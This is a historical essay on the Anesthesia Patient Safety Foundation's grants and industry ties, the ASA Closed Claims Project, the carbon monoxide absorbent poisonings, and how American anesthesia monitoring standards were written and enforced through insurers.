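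### Grants, simulators and projects that failed

The foundation spent nearly 70 percent of its 1986 income on research. It received 27 applications that year and funded four, and the directors said they would have funded more with a larger budget. Each grant was limited to $35,000, lasted one year and did not cover a university's overhead costs. Siker counted $1,288,134 in grants over the first nine years, or about $143,000 a year. The program later grew to roughly $1 million a year in 2008 and 2009. By 2020 the foundation had given more than $13.5 million to 145 lead researchers, according to *Our Founders and Their Gift of Core Principles* (Warner and Stoelting, 2020).

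Keats, the skeptic the founders had recruited, ran the first grant reviews. People who set up a foundation to prevent accidents are likely to believe that most deaths are preventable, and they may go easy on a study that assumes it, but Keats would not. He modeled the reviews on the panels of senior scientists who judge applications to the National Institutes of Health. Hamilton, his opponent in the argument over error, also sat on the board. Keats eventually handed the committee over to Cooper and wrote to him that he was surprised and pleased by how well it had worked.

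The best-known early grant paid for Gaba's simulator study, which used a realistic mannequin in an operating room. A simulator lets a researcher put many anesthesiologists through the same emergency, which is impossible with real patients because the worst emergencies are so rare. In 1988 the foundation gave Gaba another grant, for a course on handling critical incidents, and paid Michael Good at the University of Florida to study whether simulation could teach clinical skills. It also helped organize some of the first meetings on medical simulation. Cooper considers simulation one of the most important results of the research program. He acknowledges a special interest in the subject, but other medical specialties have since adopted simulators.

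The foundation also worked with the ASA to produce its safety videotapes, which the drug company Burroughs Wellcome distributed to every anesthesia department in the country. In 1987 the foundation held a two-day meeting on the dangers of cutting costs in anesthesia. It published the proceedings as a book, which staff at many hospitals used when asking for more resources.

Other projects failed. The founders planned a Grand Anesthesia Safety Symposium but canceled it because hardly anyone registered. Cooper calls it a flop and isn't sure whether people lacked interest or the organizers didn't know how to sell it. The founders also wanted every anesthesiology residency and nurse anesthetist program to teach one safety curriculum, which the foundation would keep up to date, but the programs never adopted it. The foundation campaigned for every hospital to use electronic anesthesia records and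 for surgical suites to run with the discipline of an aircraft carrier's flight deck, but it achieved neither goal. It also didn't build the incident-reporting network that its directors kept discussing.

Eichhorn explains that these projects required costly changes across the whole profession, which a small foundation could not bring about. The successes fit his explanation, because the foundation could mail a newsletter or pay a researcher without anyone else's agreement, while a common curriculum needed the consent of every training program in the country. The foundation's independence from large organizations made it easier to speak, but left it without their power to get things done.

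### Monitor makers on the board

Cooper thinks the foundation's most important early action was its strong support for pulse oximetry and, later, capnography. Some of its directors worked for companies that stood to gain from this support. William New was chairman of Nellcor, whose main product was a pulse oximeter. Ohmeda, which also sold oximeters, and Hewlett-Packard, which made patient monitors, had directors too. New and the head of research at Anaquest, a maker of anesthetic drugs, sat on the committee that reviewed grant applications.

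The newsletter, which an equipment maker's staff printed, praised the monitors and also taught anesthesiologists how to persuade a hospital to buy them. In *Plans Outlined to Help Departments Get Needed Safety Hardware*, Cass (1987) advised anesthesiologists to win over the surgeons first, because administrators listened to them, and to send the administrators reading material in small packets. Anesthesiologists could also mention that patients might prefer a rival hospital that had the equipment, and that a hospital without it would struggle to defend itself in court.

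Warner and Stoelting, who both served as the foundation's president, answer that a shared commitment to patient safety "negated" any concerns about conflicts of interest. They only assert this, and most people with a conflict of interest would say the same. A better defense is that some of the dangers were in the machines themselves, and only the manufacturers could redesign a control that let an anesthetist shut off the oxygen by mistake. Another is that the manufacturers were competitors. Ohmeda and North American Drager, the two main makers of anesthesia machines, were both represented on the board, and each had a reason to object if the foundation favored the other. Their rivalry protected against favoritism toward one brand, but all the companies that made monitors would gain if hospitals bought more of them.

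Cass managed risk for the Joint Underwriters Association of Massachusetts, a malpractice insurer, so he did not work for an equipment maker either. The insurer gave a 20 percent discount to anesthesiologists who consistently used both pulse oximetry and capnography. It sold no monitors and would have lost money on the discount if the monitors had made no difference to claims, so the discount is good evidence that it expected them to work. The discount is weaker evidence that the monitors were worth their price, because hospitals paid for them while the insurer saved on claims.

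The foundation also published bad news about its donors. In 1996 it was the first to publicize a contaminated batch of the anesthetic sevoflurane. Abbott sold the drug in the United States, and APSF listed the company among its patrons in the mid-1990s. A later newsletter column put readers' equipment problems to a panel that usually included the manufacturer, which gave the company a chance to fix the fault and defend itself. But Eichhorn mentions that in the late 1980s the foundation also publicized and helped distribute books published by the two major makers of anesthesia machines. Nobody appears to have documented a case in which a company changed or suppressed something the foundation meant to publish, but its history was written mostly by its own officers, who would be the least likely to record one.

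This conflict of interest matters most when the evidence is weak. Stoelting argues that insisting on proof can delay useful safety technology, and he names pulse oximetry and capnography as examples. His argument has some merit, because anesthetic deaths are so rare that a trial would need an enormous number of patients to detect a difference. But a company selling a monitor that didn't work could make the same argument, so a foundation whose donors sell the technology needs outside tests more than most. The foundation did fund some, including a study at the Massachusetts General Hospital of what capnography added to pulse oximetry. Eichhorn says the results helped persuade the ASA to make carbon dioxide monitoring mandatory.

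### The blood pressure campaign and current finances

The same question has come up over blood pressure. Anesthetists usually measure it with an arm cuff that inflates every few minutes, so a sudden drop can go unnoticed between readings. Newer devices measure it continuously, some with a finger cuff. APSF's *Enhancing Patient Safety with Continuous Blood Pressure Monitoring*, a campaign page that carries sponsors' names, argues that low pressure is common even in low-risk surgery and raises the risk of serious complications. In June 2025 the foundation held a briefing on Capitol Hill to urge making continuous monitoring the standard of care. The medical device company BD was one of the sponsors, according to APSF's *Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation Hosts Capitol Hill Briefing*. BD sells such a monitor. When BD (2026) announced a new version in April, it quoted the chair of one of the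 foundation's committees, who called it "a landmark technology to improve global patient safety."

The foundation may be right about these monitors, as it was when it backed the pulse oximeter early on. But it is easier to show that a device reduces episodes of low blood pressure than to show that it prevents heart attacks or deaths, and a company that sells the device is helping to pay for the case for it. In its newsletter, APSF (2025) still states that it does not write or issue standards.

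BD is one of six companies at the foundation's top level of corporate support, which costs $60,000 a year. The others include GE HealthCare and Medtronic, which now owns the Nellcor brand. At the rates given in APSF's *Corporate and Community Donors* (2026), this year's corporate partners give a total of $520,000, and Medtronic has provided another $150,000 for a research grant. The ASA is still the largest single donor, at $323,000, but the companies together give about twice as much.

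In 2024 the foundation took in $2.40 million, of which $1.34 million was contributions and most of the rest came from selling assets and from investment income. It spent $2.51 million. In 2023 it had no employees and about 125 volunteers, according to its tax return on GuideStar, but it pays some of its officers and directors, including $126,000 to its president in 2024. It ended 2024 with net assets of $15.9 million, enough to cover about six years of spending without donations. The founders needed equipment makers' money to start the foundation in 1985, but it could now pay for a campaign about monitors without that money.

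## Who reviewed anesthesia accidents

Premise 3 is that incidents reach reviewers who learn from them. This happened in American anesthesia, but mostly outside the foundation. The ASA studied malpractice claims, children's hospitals later pooled reports of their worst events, and public health officials investigated at least one cluster of poisonings.

### Four ways to review an accident

Suppose a breathing hose comes loose during a gallbladder operation. Nobody notices for several minutes, and the patient suffers brain damage.

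An anesthesiologist who had been in the room could write a confidential incident report within days. Like Cooper's interviews, these reports could also record the many problems caught before they did harm, such as a loose hose. But people report only what they notice and are willing to admit, so the number of reports is a poor measure of the number of accidents. OR Manager describes a pediatric anesthesia project in which reports rose from 149 to 387 per 10,000 anesthetics after data entry became mandatory and the organizers asked staff what had put them off reporting. Some had feared punishment, and others thought reporting had no value. The increase presumably did not mean that care had become less safe.

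If the family sued, the insurer would compile a file that included sworn testimony and expert opinions, which incident reports don't contain. Researchers could study the file once the claim closed. But claims take about five years from the injury to close and reach researchers, many injured patients never make a claim, and there is no file when someone reconnects a hose in time to prevent harm.

The hospital might also belong to a case registry, whose members agree to send in every case of a defined kind. If they also send in the number of anesthetics they gave, researchers can calculate a rate. A registry of cardiac arrests in anesthetized children, set up in 1994, worked this way. *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999) reports that 63 institutions submitted nearly 300 cases from more than a million anesthetics, a rate of 2.7 arrests per 10,000.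 But a registry covers only the hospitals that join and the kinds of event its organizers thought to define.

Finally, a team could go to the hospital, keep the anesthesia machine as it was, check the alarm settings, and interview the staff while they still remembered the details. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates airliner crashes this way. It is the best way to find out why one hose came loose, but it is expensive, and investigators cannot tell from a single accident how often hoses come loose elsewhere.

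### The Closed Claims Project

The ASA chose to study claims. *Closed Claims Study Seeks Data* (Ward, 1986) traces the idea to a lawyer friend of Richard Solazzi, a trainee anesthesiologist at the University of Washington. She suggested that insurers' files held a lot of information about what went wrong in anesthesia. Solazzi and Ward, a professor there, went through ten years of Aetna's insurance files for Washington State, along with records from the county medical examiner and two large hospital systems. Pierce was then editing a book on anesthesia mishaps and included their data, which persuaded the ASA's officers to pursue a national survey. In 1984 Pierce, as the ASA's president, started the Closed Claims Project, and the society's Committee on Professional Liability, chaired by Cheney, took it on.

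The committee needed private companies to open their legal files to outsiders. It approached physician-owned insurers and one large commercial company, St. Paul Fire and Marine, and Ward called their cooperation outstanding. The insurers had something to gain, since anesthesia was costing them far more than its share, and the project gave its data to any participating company that asked. They also risked little, because the project recorded no names of patients, doctors, hospitals or companies, and nobody could match a database entry to its source file. By 1999 the project had more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurers, which together covered about 14,500 of the country's roughly 23,000 practicing anesthesiologists. The ASA paid for the whole project.

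Volunteers, all practicing anesthesiologists, read closed claim files at insurers' offices. A typical file held the hospital and anesthesia records, statements from the staff, expert reviews, summaries of testimony and the amount paid. The reviewers skipped claims for damaged teeth, because anesthesiologists already understood the causes, and claims whose files were too thin to reconstruct the events. For each remaining claim, the reviewer filled in a standard form covering the patient, the operation, the sequence of events, the injury, the quality of care and the payment, and wrote a summary of what had happened. An anesthesiologist on the project's staff then checked the reviewer's judgments about cause and care. If the two disagreed, a second investigator looked at the claim, and if the disagreement continued, three investigators discussed it and decided.

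Reviewers recorded on the form whether monitors available at the time of the review would have prevented the injury, even if those monitors had not existed when the accident happened. A suffocation in 1975 could therefore count as preventable by a pulse oximeter, which came on the market years later. This judgment concerned what the specialty could do next. The form covered separately whether the anesthesiologist had been at fault.

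Early results suggested that monitors would save more money than they cost. Reviewers of 156 claims thought that monitoring oxygen and carbon dioxide would have prevented 20 percent of the complications, and those complications accounted for $13 million of the $24 million paid. In 1989 Tinker and four colleagues reviewed 1,175 claims. They judged about a third of the injuries preventable with more monitoring, and these had cost eleven times as much as the others, according to APSF's *ASA Closed Claims Study Tallies 8 Publications*.

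The best-known analysis covers accidents involving breathing. Caplan, Posner and colleagues (1990), in *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia*, found that these made up 522 of the 1,541 claims then in the database, or 34 percent, more than any other kind of injury. The patient died or suffered brain damage in 85 percent of them, and the median payment was $200,000. Reviewers considered 72 percent preventable with better monitoring. Three causes explained about three quarters of the cases:

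| Cause | Claims | Share of the 522 | What reviewers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate ventilation | 196 | 38% | The patient had not breathed enough, but nobody could tell exactly why; care was substandard in 90% |
| Tube in the gullet | 94 | 18% | Listening to the chest often gave false reassurance |
| Difficulty placing the tube | 87 | 17% | Better monitoring would have prevented only 36% |

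Anesthesiologists had long checked the position of the tube by listening for breath sounds with a stethoscope. In the cases where the tube had gone into the gullet and the chart recorded this test, the test led to the wrong conclusion 48 percent of the time. This is firmer evidence than the 72 percent, because the reviewers took it from the charts instead of judging what a monitor would have done. It is not the test's overall failure rate, because when the test worked, the anesthesiologist moved the tube, nobody was hurt, and no claim followed.

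Claims also helped reveal rare events that no single hospital would see often enough to recognize. Among the first 900, the project found 14 young, healthy patients whose hearts had suddenly stopped during spinal anesthesia, an injection that numbs the lower body. Staff had resuscitated them properly, but six died and the other eight had permanent brain damage. The investigators suspected that during spinal anesthesia, chest compressions did not push enough blood to the brain, and they advised giving epinephrine early. Cheney cites later reports from other doctors confirming that the problem comes on suddenly and that early drug treatment works.

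The files did not show how many anesthetics the claims came from, because insurers kept no count. The 522 breathing claims could have come from five million operations or fifty million, so they showed which accidents led to the most claims, but not how likely a patient was to have an accident. The claims were not a fair sample of accidents either. Metzner, Posner and colleagues (2011) explain in *Closed claims' analysis* that claims lean toward severe, expensive injuries, and that some people sue without any apparent injury.

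The reviewers' judgments had weaknesses too. A reviewer who knows that the patient died is more likely to think the care was poor, a problem called outcome bias. Cheney described the reliability of the review process as within the accepted range, but Metzner and colleagues, two of whom belonged to the project's own team, listed poor agreement between reviewers among its limitations. Cheney and Metzner's group both accept that claims can suggest a cause or a remedy but cannot test it.

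The project's founders knew that lawsuits were a skewed sample of accidents. Ward described two other studies under consideration. One would gather cases from the weekly meetings where teaching hospitals discuss deaths and complications. The other would use the files of medical examiners, almost half of whom said they reviewed all or most of the anesthetic deaths reported to them. Either study would have included accidents that never led to a claim.

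### The network and the investigators

The foundation's directors repeatedly debated a more ambitious reporting network. Eichhorn writes that it would have collected anonymous, legally protected accounts of accidents and issued recommendations. A team of experienced anesthesiologists and specialists in human error would also have been ready to fly within hours to any hospital where an anesthetic had gone catastrophically wrong. The team would have helped with the investigation or even directed it, entirely separately from regulators and lawsuits. The foundation built neither the reporting system nor the team. Eichhorn blames a lack of time and money in a mostly volunteer organization, and "automatic strong resistance from multiple quarters." He does not say who resisted.

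If the foundation had tried to investigate accidents itself, it would probably have struggled to get access. Congress gave the NTSB the power to enter a crash site and demand records, but the foundation would have needed each hospital's permission. A hospital facing a lawsuit over a brain-damaged patient would have had to let outsiders interview its staff and trust that their notes would not reach the family's lawyer. The hospitals with the most to hide would have been the least likely to agree.

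Such a team might still have learned things that the claims could not show. The files for the 196 inadequate ventilation claims did not contain enough information to identify the exact cause. Caplan and colleagues concluded that understanding these accidents might require people to start collecting data as soon as they recognized a problem.

The foundation did help other people collect cases. It paid for a registry of patients who suffered brain or nerve injuries after shoulder surgery in a semi-upright position, in which blood pressure in the brain can fall too low. It also helped fund the launch of a reporting system for children's hospitals.

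### Carbon monoxide on Monday mornings

The clearest example of how the foundation handled an accident is Monday morning carbon monoxide poisoning. Agreed recommendations came 15 years after the first patient at Duke University's hospital.

In January 1990 a 76-year-old woman was having thyroid surgery at Duke. Her pulse oximeter read 99 to 100 percent throughout. The hospital's laboratory happened to measure carbon monoxide in every blood sample it received for gas analysis, and it found that 28 percent of her hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, was carrying carbon monoxide instead. The normal level in a nonsmoker is under 3 percent. An ordinary pulse oximeter cannot tell the two apart, so the monitor that the foundation had strongly promoted gave no warning. She woke up with a headache, which went away after treatment with oxygen under pressure. Moon (1994), in *Cause of CO Poisoning,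 Relation to Halogenated Agents Still Not Clear*, recalls that he and his colleagues at Duke first suspected the hospital's gas supply and found nothing wrong with it. After a second case about six weeks later, they tested the anesthesia machine and found carbon monoxide in the canister of carbon dioxide absorbent.

The Duke doctors published a short abstract for the ASA's 1990 annual meeting, and anesthesiologists at Emory and Northwestern universities contacted them at once with similar cases. At the meeting, they talked with the companies that made the absorbent and the anesthetics. They noticed that the operating rooms involved had been unused for at least two days.

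The three hospitals reported their cases to public health authorities that October. Duke and Northwestern investigated their own cases. In Atlanta, county and state officials worked with the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CDC's *Elevated Intraoperative Blood Carboxyhemoglobin Levels in Surgical Patients* reports that the investigators compared each of 15 poisoned patients with two others who had surgery in the same year. The odds that the anesthesia machine had been idle for at least 24 hours were about 80 times higher for the poisoned patients. With so few patients, the true figure could have been anywhere from 7 to more than 2,000, but even a figure of 7 would link the poisonings to idle machines.

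In March 1991 the foundation's newsletter published a one-page account, Moon's (1991) *Carbon Monoxide Gas May Be Linked to CO2 absorbent*. Eichhorn calls it the first report, although the Duke abstract had appeared the year before. It described 28 cases, none with severe complications, and listed three precautions: flushing the canister with oxygen for a minute before each case, keeping fresh gas flowing at a high rate during surgery, and replacing the absorbent after a day of disuse. Moon asked readers to mail reports of any cases to him or to one of two colleagues at the hospitals where the three worked, and the foundation itself did not collect them.

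Moon dated the first Atlanta case to May 1985, almost five years before the case of the woman at Duke. A national network might have connected the hospitals sooner, but it could only have collected cases that somebody had noticed. All three hospitals found theirs by luck, because their laboratories routinely ran a test that most others did not.

The foundation gave Moon a research grant for 1993. By June 1994 he had ruled out several explanations and suspected that something in the patient's breath was reacting with the absorbent, but he could not reproduce the poisoning in the laboratory. In the newsletter's June 1994 issue, the anesthesiologist Lentz reported a new case from Florida, in which a woman having sinus surgery reached 31.5 percent and recovered fully (*CO Poisoning During Anesthesia Poses Puzzles*, 1994).

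Three months later, two researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, traced the carbon monoxide to dried-out absorbent. In *UCSF Research Shows CO Comes from CO2 Absorbent*, Fang and Eger (1994) described passing anesthetic gases through absorbent they had dried to different degrees. Absorbent with its normal water content, about 13 to 15 percent, produced no appreciable carbon monoxide. Completely dry absorbent produced a great deal with some of the gases, particularly desflurane, the newest. Oxygen left running on a Friday would dry out the canister by Monday. The finding also weakened the case for one of the 1991 precautions, high gas flows. These dilute carbon monoxide but also dry the absorbent, so Fang and Eger recommended low flows for most of the operation.

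Fang and Eger announced their results in the newsletter before any journal had reviewed them. Ohmeda, an early donor to the foundation and the seller of desflurane, paid for part of the work, and Eger was a consultant to the company. Even so, their results showed desflurane to be the worst of the gases, which counts in favor of their independence. In an editor's note, *Source of Toxic CO Explained* (1994), APSF acknowledged that the newsletter's editors had deleted the drug's name from the Florida report in June, under a policy of neither endorsing nor warning against specific brands. They made an exception for Fang and Eger. Leaving out the product's name would deprive an accident investigation of one of its most useful facts.

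The problem returned in a worse form in 2003. In October, an anesthesiologist told the foundation about an overheated canister and a burned valve. The ASA and the FDA knew of three or four similar reports, and ECRI, the equipment-testing nonprofit, had identified four fires over several years. Most involved sevoflurane, another anesthetic, and a dried-out absorbent that contained barium hydroxide. In a laboratory test of this combination at the Medical College of Wisconsin, the absorber burst into flames after 53 minutes. *Canister Fires Become A Hot Safety Concern* (Olympio and Morell, 2003) told readers to send further cases to the FDA or to Abbott, which sold sevoflurane.

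The foundation held a conference on the problem in Chicago on April 27, 2005. Four medical experts spoke, along with manufacturers of absorbents, machines and anesthetics, and ten companies helped pay for the event. By then Baralyme, the absorbent involved in the American fires, was no longer on sale. *Carbon Dioxide Absorbent Desiccation Safety Conference Convened by APSF* (Olympio, 2005) reports the foundation's conclusions that hospitals should use absorbents that do not significantly break down anesthetic gases, and that those keeping the older kind should have a written policy to stop it from drying out. Suggested steps included turning off all gas when the machine was not in use and changing the absorbent on Monday mornings. The conference left the choice of absorbent to hospitals.

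Doctors at three hospitals had found the poisonings, public health officials had linked them to idle machines, and university researchers had explained them. The foundation warned tens of thousands of readers, paid for some research, and brought competing manufacturers together. It did this well, but each step depended on someone outside the foundation choosing to write to it.

### Reports that lawyers cannot obtain

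Fear of lawsuits was one obstacle to a reporting network. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery, so a doctor's frank account of a mistake could become the best evidence against that doctor. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 was meant to remove this fear. It allows the federal government to certify patient safety organizations, and reports that hospitals and clinicians prepare for them are generally protected from discovery. According to the Anesthesia Quality Institute, which the ASA created in 2008, the government completed the detailed rules in 2009.

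Confidentiality protects the report but not the patient's medical chart, so a family can still sue on the facts recorded there. But they may never see what the hospital's own reviewers concluded about the cause. Doctors are more willing to discuss an accident with one another when the report is confidential, but they are also less likely to have to explain it to the patient they hurt.

Pediatric anesthesiologists were among the first to use the new system. In 2006, a committee of the Society for Pediatric Anesthesia began the work that led to Wake Up Safe, a registry of serious events at children's hospitals, and the foundation helped fund its start. Membership is voluntary, and the registry removes the names of patients, staff and hospitals. According to the Society for Pediatric Anesthesia, member hospitals submit each event with a structured analysis of why it happened. Each hospital also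 reports how many anesthetics it gave and of what kinds, so Wake Up Safe has the denominator that the Closed Claims Project lacked.

In February 2026, Becker's Hospital Review's *AAP updates pediatric anesthesia policy* gave the registry's figures for 40 American children's hospitals. Serious events occurred in about 0.11 percent of all cases, and in 0.36 percent of those involving babies six months old or younger. Nearly a third of the events related to anesthesia were medication errors. The American Academy of Pediatrics drew on these data when it revised its policy on what hospitals need to anesthetize children safely. But hospitals that volunteer to examine their worst events are probably better than average at preventing them, so the rates may be higher elsewhere.

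Adult anesthesia in the United States had no national incident reporting system until October 2011, when the Anesthesia Quality Institute opened its Anesthesia Incident Reporting System, or AIRS. Any anesthesia provider can use it to report an unintended event or a near miss, such as a severe allergic reaction, a faulty device or an error caused by electronic records. In a column on KevinMD (2011), the ASA assured doctors that their reports would be confidential and protected from legal discovery. The designers of AIRS based its categories on a system in Australia and New Zealand, where similar work had begun in 1988, according to APSF's *The Anesthesia Incident Reporting System (AIRS)*. The United States therefore started more than 20 years later, even though it had the better-known safety foundation.

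The institute took over the Closed Claims Project in 2019, so a single body linked to the ASA now collects both lawsuits and voluntary reports. Neither system includes visits to the scene of an accident. Anesthesiology still has no equivalent of the investigation team that the foundation's directors imagined. Wake Up Safe comes closest, because its members must analyze their own accidents and its organizers have been developing a program of visits between hospitals.

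## How monitoring standards were written and enforced

A reviewer who works out why a patient died can only advise other anesthetists. Under premise 4, the lesson also has to become a standard, and people have to follow it. American anesthesiologists did both in the second half of the 1980s, with help from malpractice insurers at each step. The people who wrote the first monitoring standards learned from the insurers' files what was going wrong, and insurers later offered discounts that gave anesthesiologists a reason to comply.

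### Guidelines, standards and laws

In February 1985 the Arizona Society of Anesthesiologists recommended, as part of a set of guidelines, that ventilators have an alarm that sounds when a breathing hose comes loose. The guidelines were advisory and left much to the anesthetist, who could monitor the patient with any two of three methods: a blood pressure cuff, a continuous electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity), or a stethoscope on the chest or in the esophagus.

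A standard, as anesthesiologists came to use the word, is a rule that a hospital or professional body expects its members to follow unless they can justify an exception. The legal standard of care is different. A court decides it after an injury by asking what a reasonably careful practitioner would have done. Each side usually argues this through expert witnesses, and a profession's written rules are strong evidence. A law binds every hospital in the state, and officials can act against a hospital that breaks it even if no patient was harmed.

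The disconnection alarm moved through most of these stages in four years. Harvard's hospitals required it in 1985, the ASA required it in 1986, and New Jersey added it to its hospital regulations in 1989.

### The malpractice bill

In the mid-1970s many commercial insurers stopped selling malpractice coverage to American doctors, and others raised their premiums to three to five times the old level. Doctors responded by founding their own insurance companies. One of these was The Doctors' Company in California. Its president, Sabella (1987), reported in *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums* that it charged anesthesiologists $15,389 in 1976, when its average premium was $9,743. In 1975, ten years before Harvard had a monitoring rule, the company added a clause to its anesthesiologists' policies. The clause required them to use two methods of monitoring at once, take the temperature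 of children, and stay in the room unless someone equally competent took over.

Anesthesiologists made up 3 percent of Harvard's faculty but accounted for 12 percent of the money its malpractice insurer paid out. According to Eichhorn (2024), in *APSF 2023 Pierce Memorial Lecture Relates Anesthesia Monitoring and Technology*, the insurer took this complaint to the anesthesia chiefs of the nine Harvard hospitals, who formed a committee. Eichhorn became its chairman because he had recently directed the investigation of a disastrous oxygen pipeline accident at an Army hospital in Alabama. Cooper's letter *CRICO's Patient Safety Leadership* gives the chiefs more credit than the insurer.

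The committee read every anesthesia claim the insurer had received from 1976 through 1984. Most of the catastrophes involved a patient who was not breathing adequately and an anesthetist who had not noticed. The committee concluded that better monitoring would prevent such accidents and decided to require a minimum level of monitoring.

The rules were modest. An anesthetist had to stay with the patient, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and keep an ECG on display. Ventilation and circulation each had to be monitored continuously by at least one method from a list, and some methods, such as feeling the pulse or watching the breathing bag, needed no new equipment. Every patient on a ventilator needed a disconnection alarm, and every anesthesia machine needed an oxygen analyzer. Capnography was on the list but was not required.

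Cooper, who helped write the rules, explains why they were limited in a contribution to Miyasaka, Shelley and colleagues (2021), *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry*. The group that wrote them wanted above all to establish that a standard could exist, so it included only items that no reasonable anesthesiologist could argue against. Few people had used a pulse oximeter in 1985, and requiring its purchase would have given skeptics an argument against having any standards.

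Harvard's anesthesia department adopted the rules in March 1985 and revised them that July. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986), which announced them, reports that the committee expected resistance and met none. But Eichhorn said in a lecture nearly forty years later that the adoption took "some convincing." Thomas Hornbein, who summarized Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues for the foundation's newsletter, wrote that doctors who disliked taking orders had a further motive to accept the rules, because outsiders who wanted to control the cost and quality of care might impose worse ones if the profession wrote none.

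### What the ASA required

Pierce had started an ASA committee on standards of care during his presidency. Burton Epstein of George Washington University chaired it, and Eichhorn, its secretary, brought Harvard's standards to the committee before Harvard had published them. Eichhorn's *ASA Adopts Basic Monitoring Standards* describes how the members read the research literature along with case files from Harvard's insurer, Washington State and the Closed Claims Project. They too decided to start with monitoring.

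The ASA's House of Delegates approved the monitoring standards on October 21, 1986. The organizers had worried that physicians would reject the standards simply for telling them what to do, but the standards passed easily. Eichhorn (2020), in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*, thinks most American anesthetists already followed these practices. The standards therefore mattered most for the minority who did not. Insurers' files suggested that accidents often happened when even basic monitoring was missing.

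The first of the two standards required qualified anesthesia personnel to be in the room throughout. In the early 1980s some anesthetists still left a patient on a ventilator while they took a break or fetched a drug, and several well-publicized injuries had followed. The second standard required the anesthetist to evaluate the patient's oxygenation, ventilation, circulation and temperature continually. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (1987) defined "continual" as repeated regularly and frequently, and "continuous" as without any interruption. The standards allowed for emergencies and brief interruptions, and let the responsible anesthesiologist waive certain requirements, preferably with a written reason in the patient's record. The standards did not apply to women in labor or to the treatment of pain.

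| | Arizona guidelines, February 1985 | Harvard standards, 1985 | ASA standards, October 1986 | New Jersey regulation, February 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen analyzer | Recommended | Required | Required | Required |
| Disconnection or low-pressure alarm | Recommended | Required | Required | Required |
| Blood pressure | One of three options | Every five minutes | Every five minutes | Every five minutes |
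| ECG | One of three options | Continuous | Continuous | Required |
| Temperature | Not mentioned | Means of measuring it at hand | Means at hand; measure if a change is likely | Required |
| Pulse oximetry | Not mentioned | Optional | Encouraged | Required |
| Capnography | Not mentioned | Optional | Encouraged | Required |

The ASA committee debated requiring the two new monitors but decided this was impractical because they were expensive, they might not perform consistently, and manufacturers might not be able to supply enough of them. Pierce expected the problem to resolve on its own, because at the rate oximeters were selling, there would be one for every operating room in the country by the end of 1988.

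The ASA made pulse oximetry mandatory in 1989. Cooper believes that nearly every American anesthesiologist was using it by then. If so, the rule mostly confirmed existing practice. Some accounts date the requirement too early. David Steward, a pediatric anesthesiologist writing in the same tribute as Cooper, quotes the mandatory wording as ASA policy from October 1986, but the text approved that month only encouraged oximetry.

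Capnography took longer to become mandatory. Under the 1986 text, an anesthetist could still confirm the position of a breathing tube by clinical assessment, which often meant listening to the chest, the test that the closed claims showed to be unreliable. In February 1988 the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the ASA might eventually require a carbon dioxide monitor, and quoted James Philip, who helped write Harvard's standards, calling it "the transition period." The ASA later required capnography, partly because of the foundation-funded study at the Massachusetts General Hospital, and then extended the requirement to moderate and deep sedation, during which patients usually breathe for themselves.

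### Why the foundation left the rules to others

Pierce raised monitoring standards with the foundation's directors in December 1985, partly because he knew three groups were already working on them. Two were the Harvard and ASA committees. The third was the Anesthesia Safety Consortium, an industry-funded group of anesthesiologists and company representatives. Its draft list included capnography and a means of measuring the patient's oxygenation, expensive equipment that the two medical committees chose not to require.

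Eichhorn does not explain why the directors eventually chose education and advocacy over writing rules. They probably did so because the foundation had no members to bind and the ASA committee was already working on standards. Given the foundation's ties to the makers of monitors, a list of compulsory monitors under its name would also have looked like advertising. Cooper writes in the Aoyagi tribute that the founders avoided promoting particular technologies for this reason. This is hard to reconcile with Eichhorn, who calls strong support for oximetry and capnography a major early theme of the foundation, or with Cooper's own view that this support was its most important early action. Perhaps Cooper meant that the foundation avoided favoring one manufacturer's product.

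The foundation contributed by publishing the argument over which monitoring was essential. *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring??* (Gravenstein, 1986), written on behalf of the executive committee for the first newsletter, printed most of the Harvard text beside the Arizona and consortium lists. Gravenstein proposed that a monitor was essential if an anesthetist would cancel a routine operation when neither it nor an equivalent was available. Applying this test to a healthy six-year-old having tubes put in his ears, he found that competent people would disagree about almost everything except the presence of a skilled anesthetist. He still expected national rules, and asked readers to send in their ideas.

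The foundation's officers helped write monitoring standards at other organizations. Cooper helped write Harvard's standards. Pierce, the foundation's president, sat on the ASA committee. Eichhorn edited the foundation's newsletter while he was the ASA committee's secretary, and he had chaired Harvard's committee. In his account of the foundation's first 40 years, Eichhorn credits it with giving the ASA standards the "strongest possible backing," chiefly through Pierce and himself. This arrangement let the foundation support a standard without having to defend it as its own, and the ASA's vote gave the standard an authority that a private foundation with fewer than three dozen directors could not have given it.

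### Courts and insurers

The ASA had no inspectors, and its members followed the standards largely because of their legal exposure if a patient was injured. Both committees chose the term "standards of care" rather than "guidelines" or "recommendations" because they wanted the legal consequences. Eichhorn describes a case in which a patient was harmed during a willful departure from the standards as a "guaranteed automatic loser" for the anesthetist. He exaggerates a little, since the patient's lawyer would still have to show that the departure caused the injury. But the lawyer no longer needed an expert to persuade the jury that a careful anesthetist would have had a disconnection alarm, because the anesthetist's own profession had put that in writing. An anesthetist who had complied could also cite the standards in defense.

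The threat worked so well that the profession became wary of using it again. Eichhorn thinks it highly unlikely that the ASA will ever write another detailed standard of care, in part because of the legal stakes. The ASA now issues "practice parameters" after exhaustive literature searches and statistical reviews, though some people argue that plaintiffs' lawyers treat these as standards too. The monitoring standards remain in force, and the ASA reaffirmed them in December 2020 (*Standards for Basic Anesthetic Monitoring*, 2020).

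Lawsuits punish the few anesthetists whose patients are injured, often years later, while insurers could influence every anesthetist they covered when the annual premium came due. APSF's *ASA Panel Examines Improved Anesthesia Mortality/Morbidity* reports that an official of the St. Paul insurance company told an ASA panel that an insurer losing money on a specialty can raise premiums, work harder to contain the cost of claims, or work to prevent claims. Several insurers tried prevention by charging less to anesthesiologists who agreed to monitor their patients.

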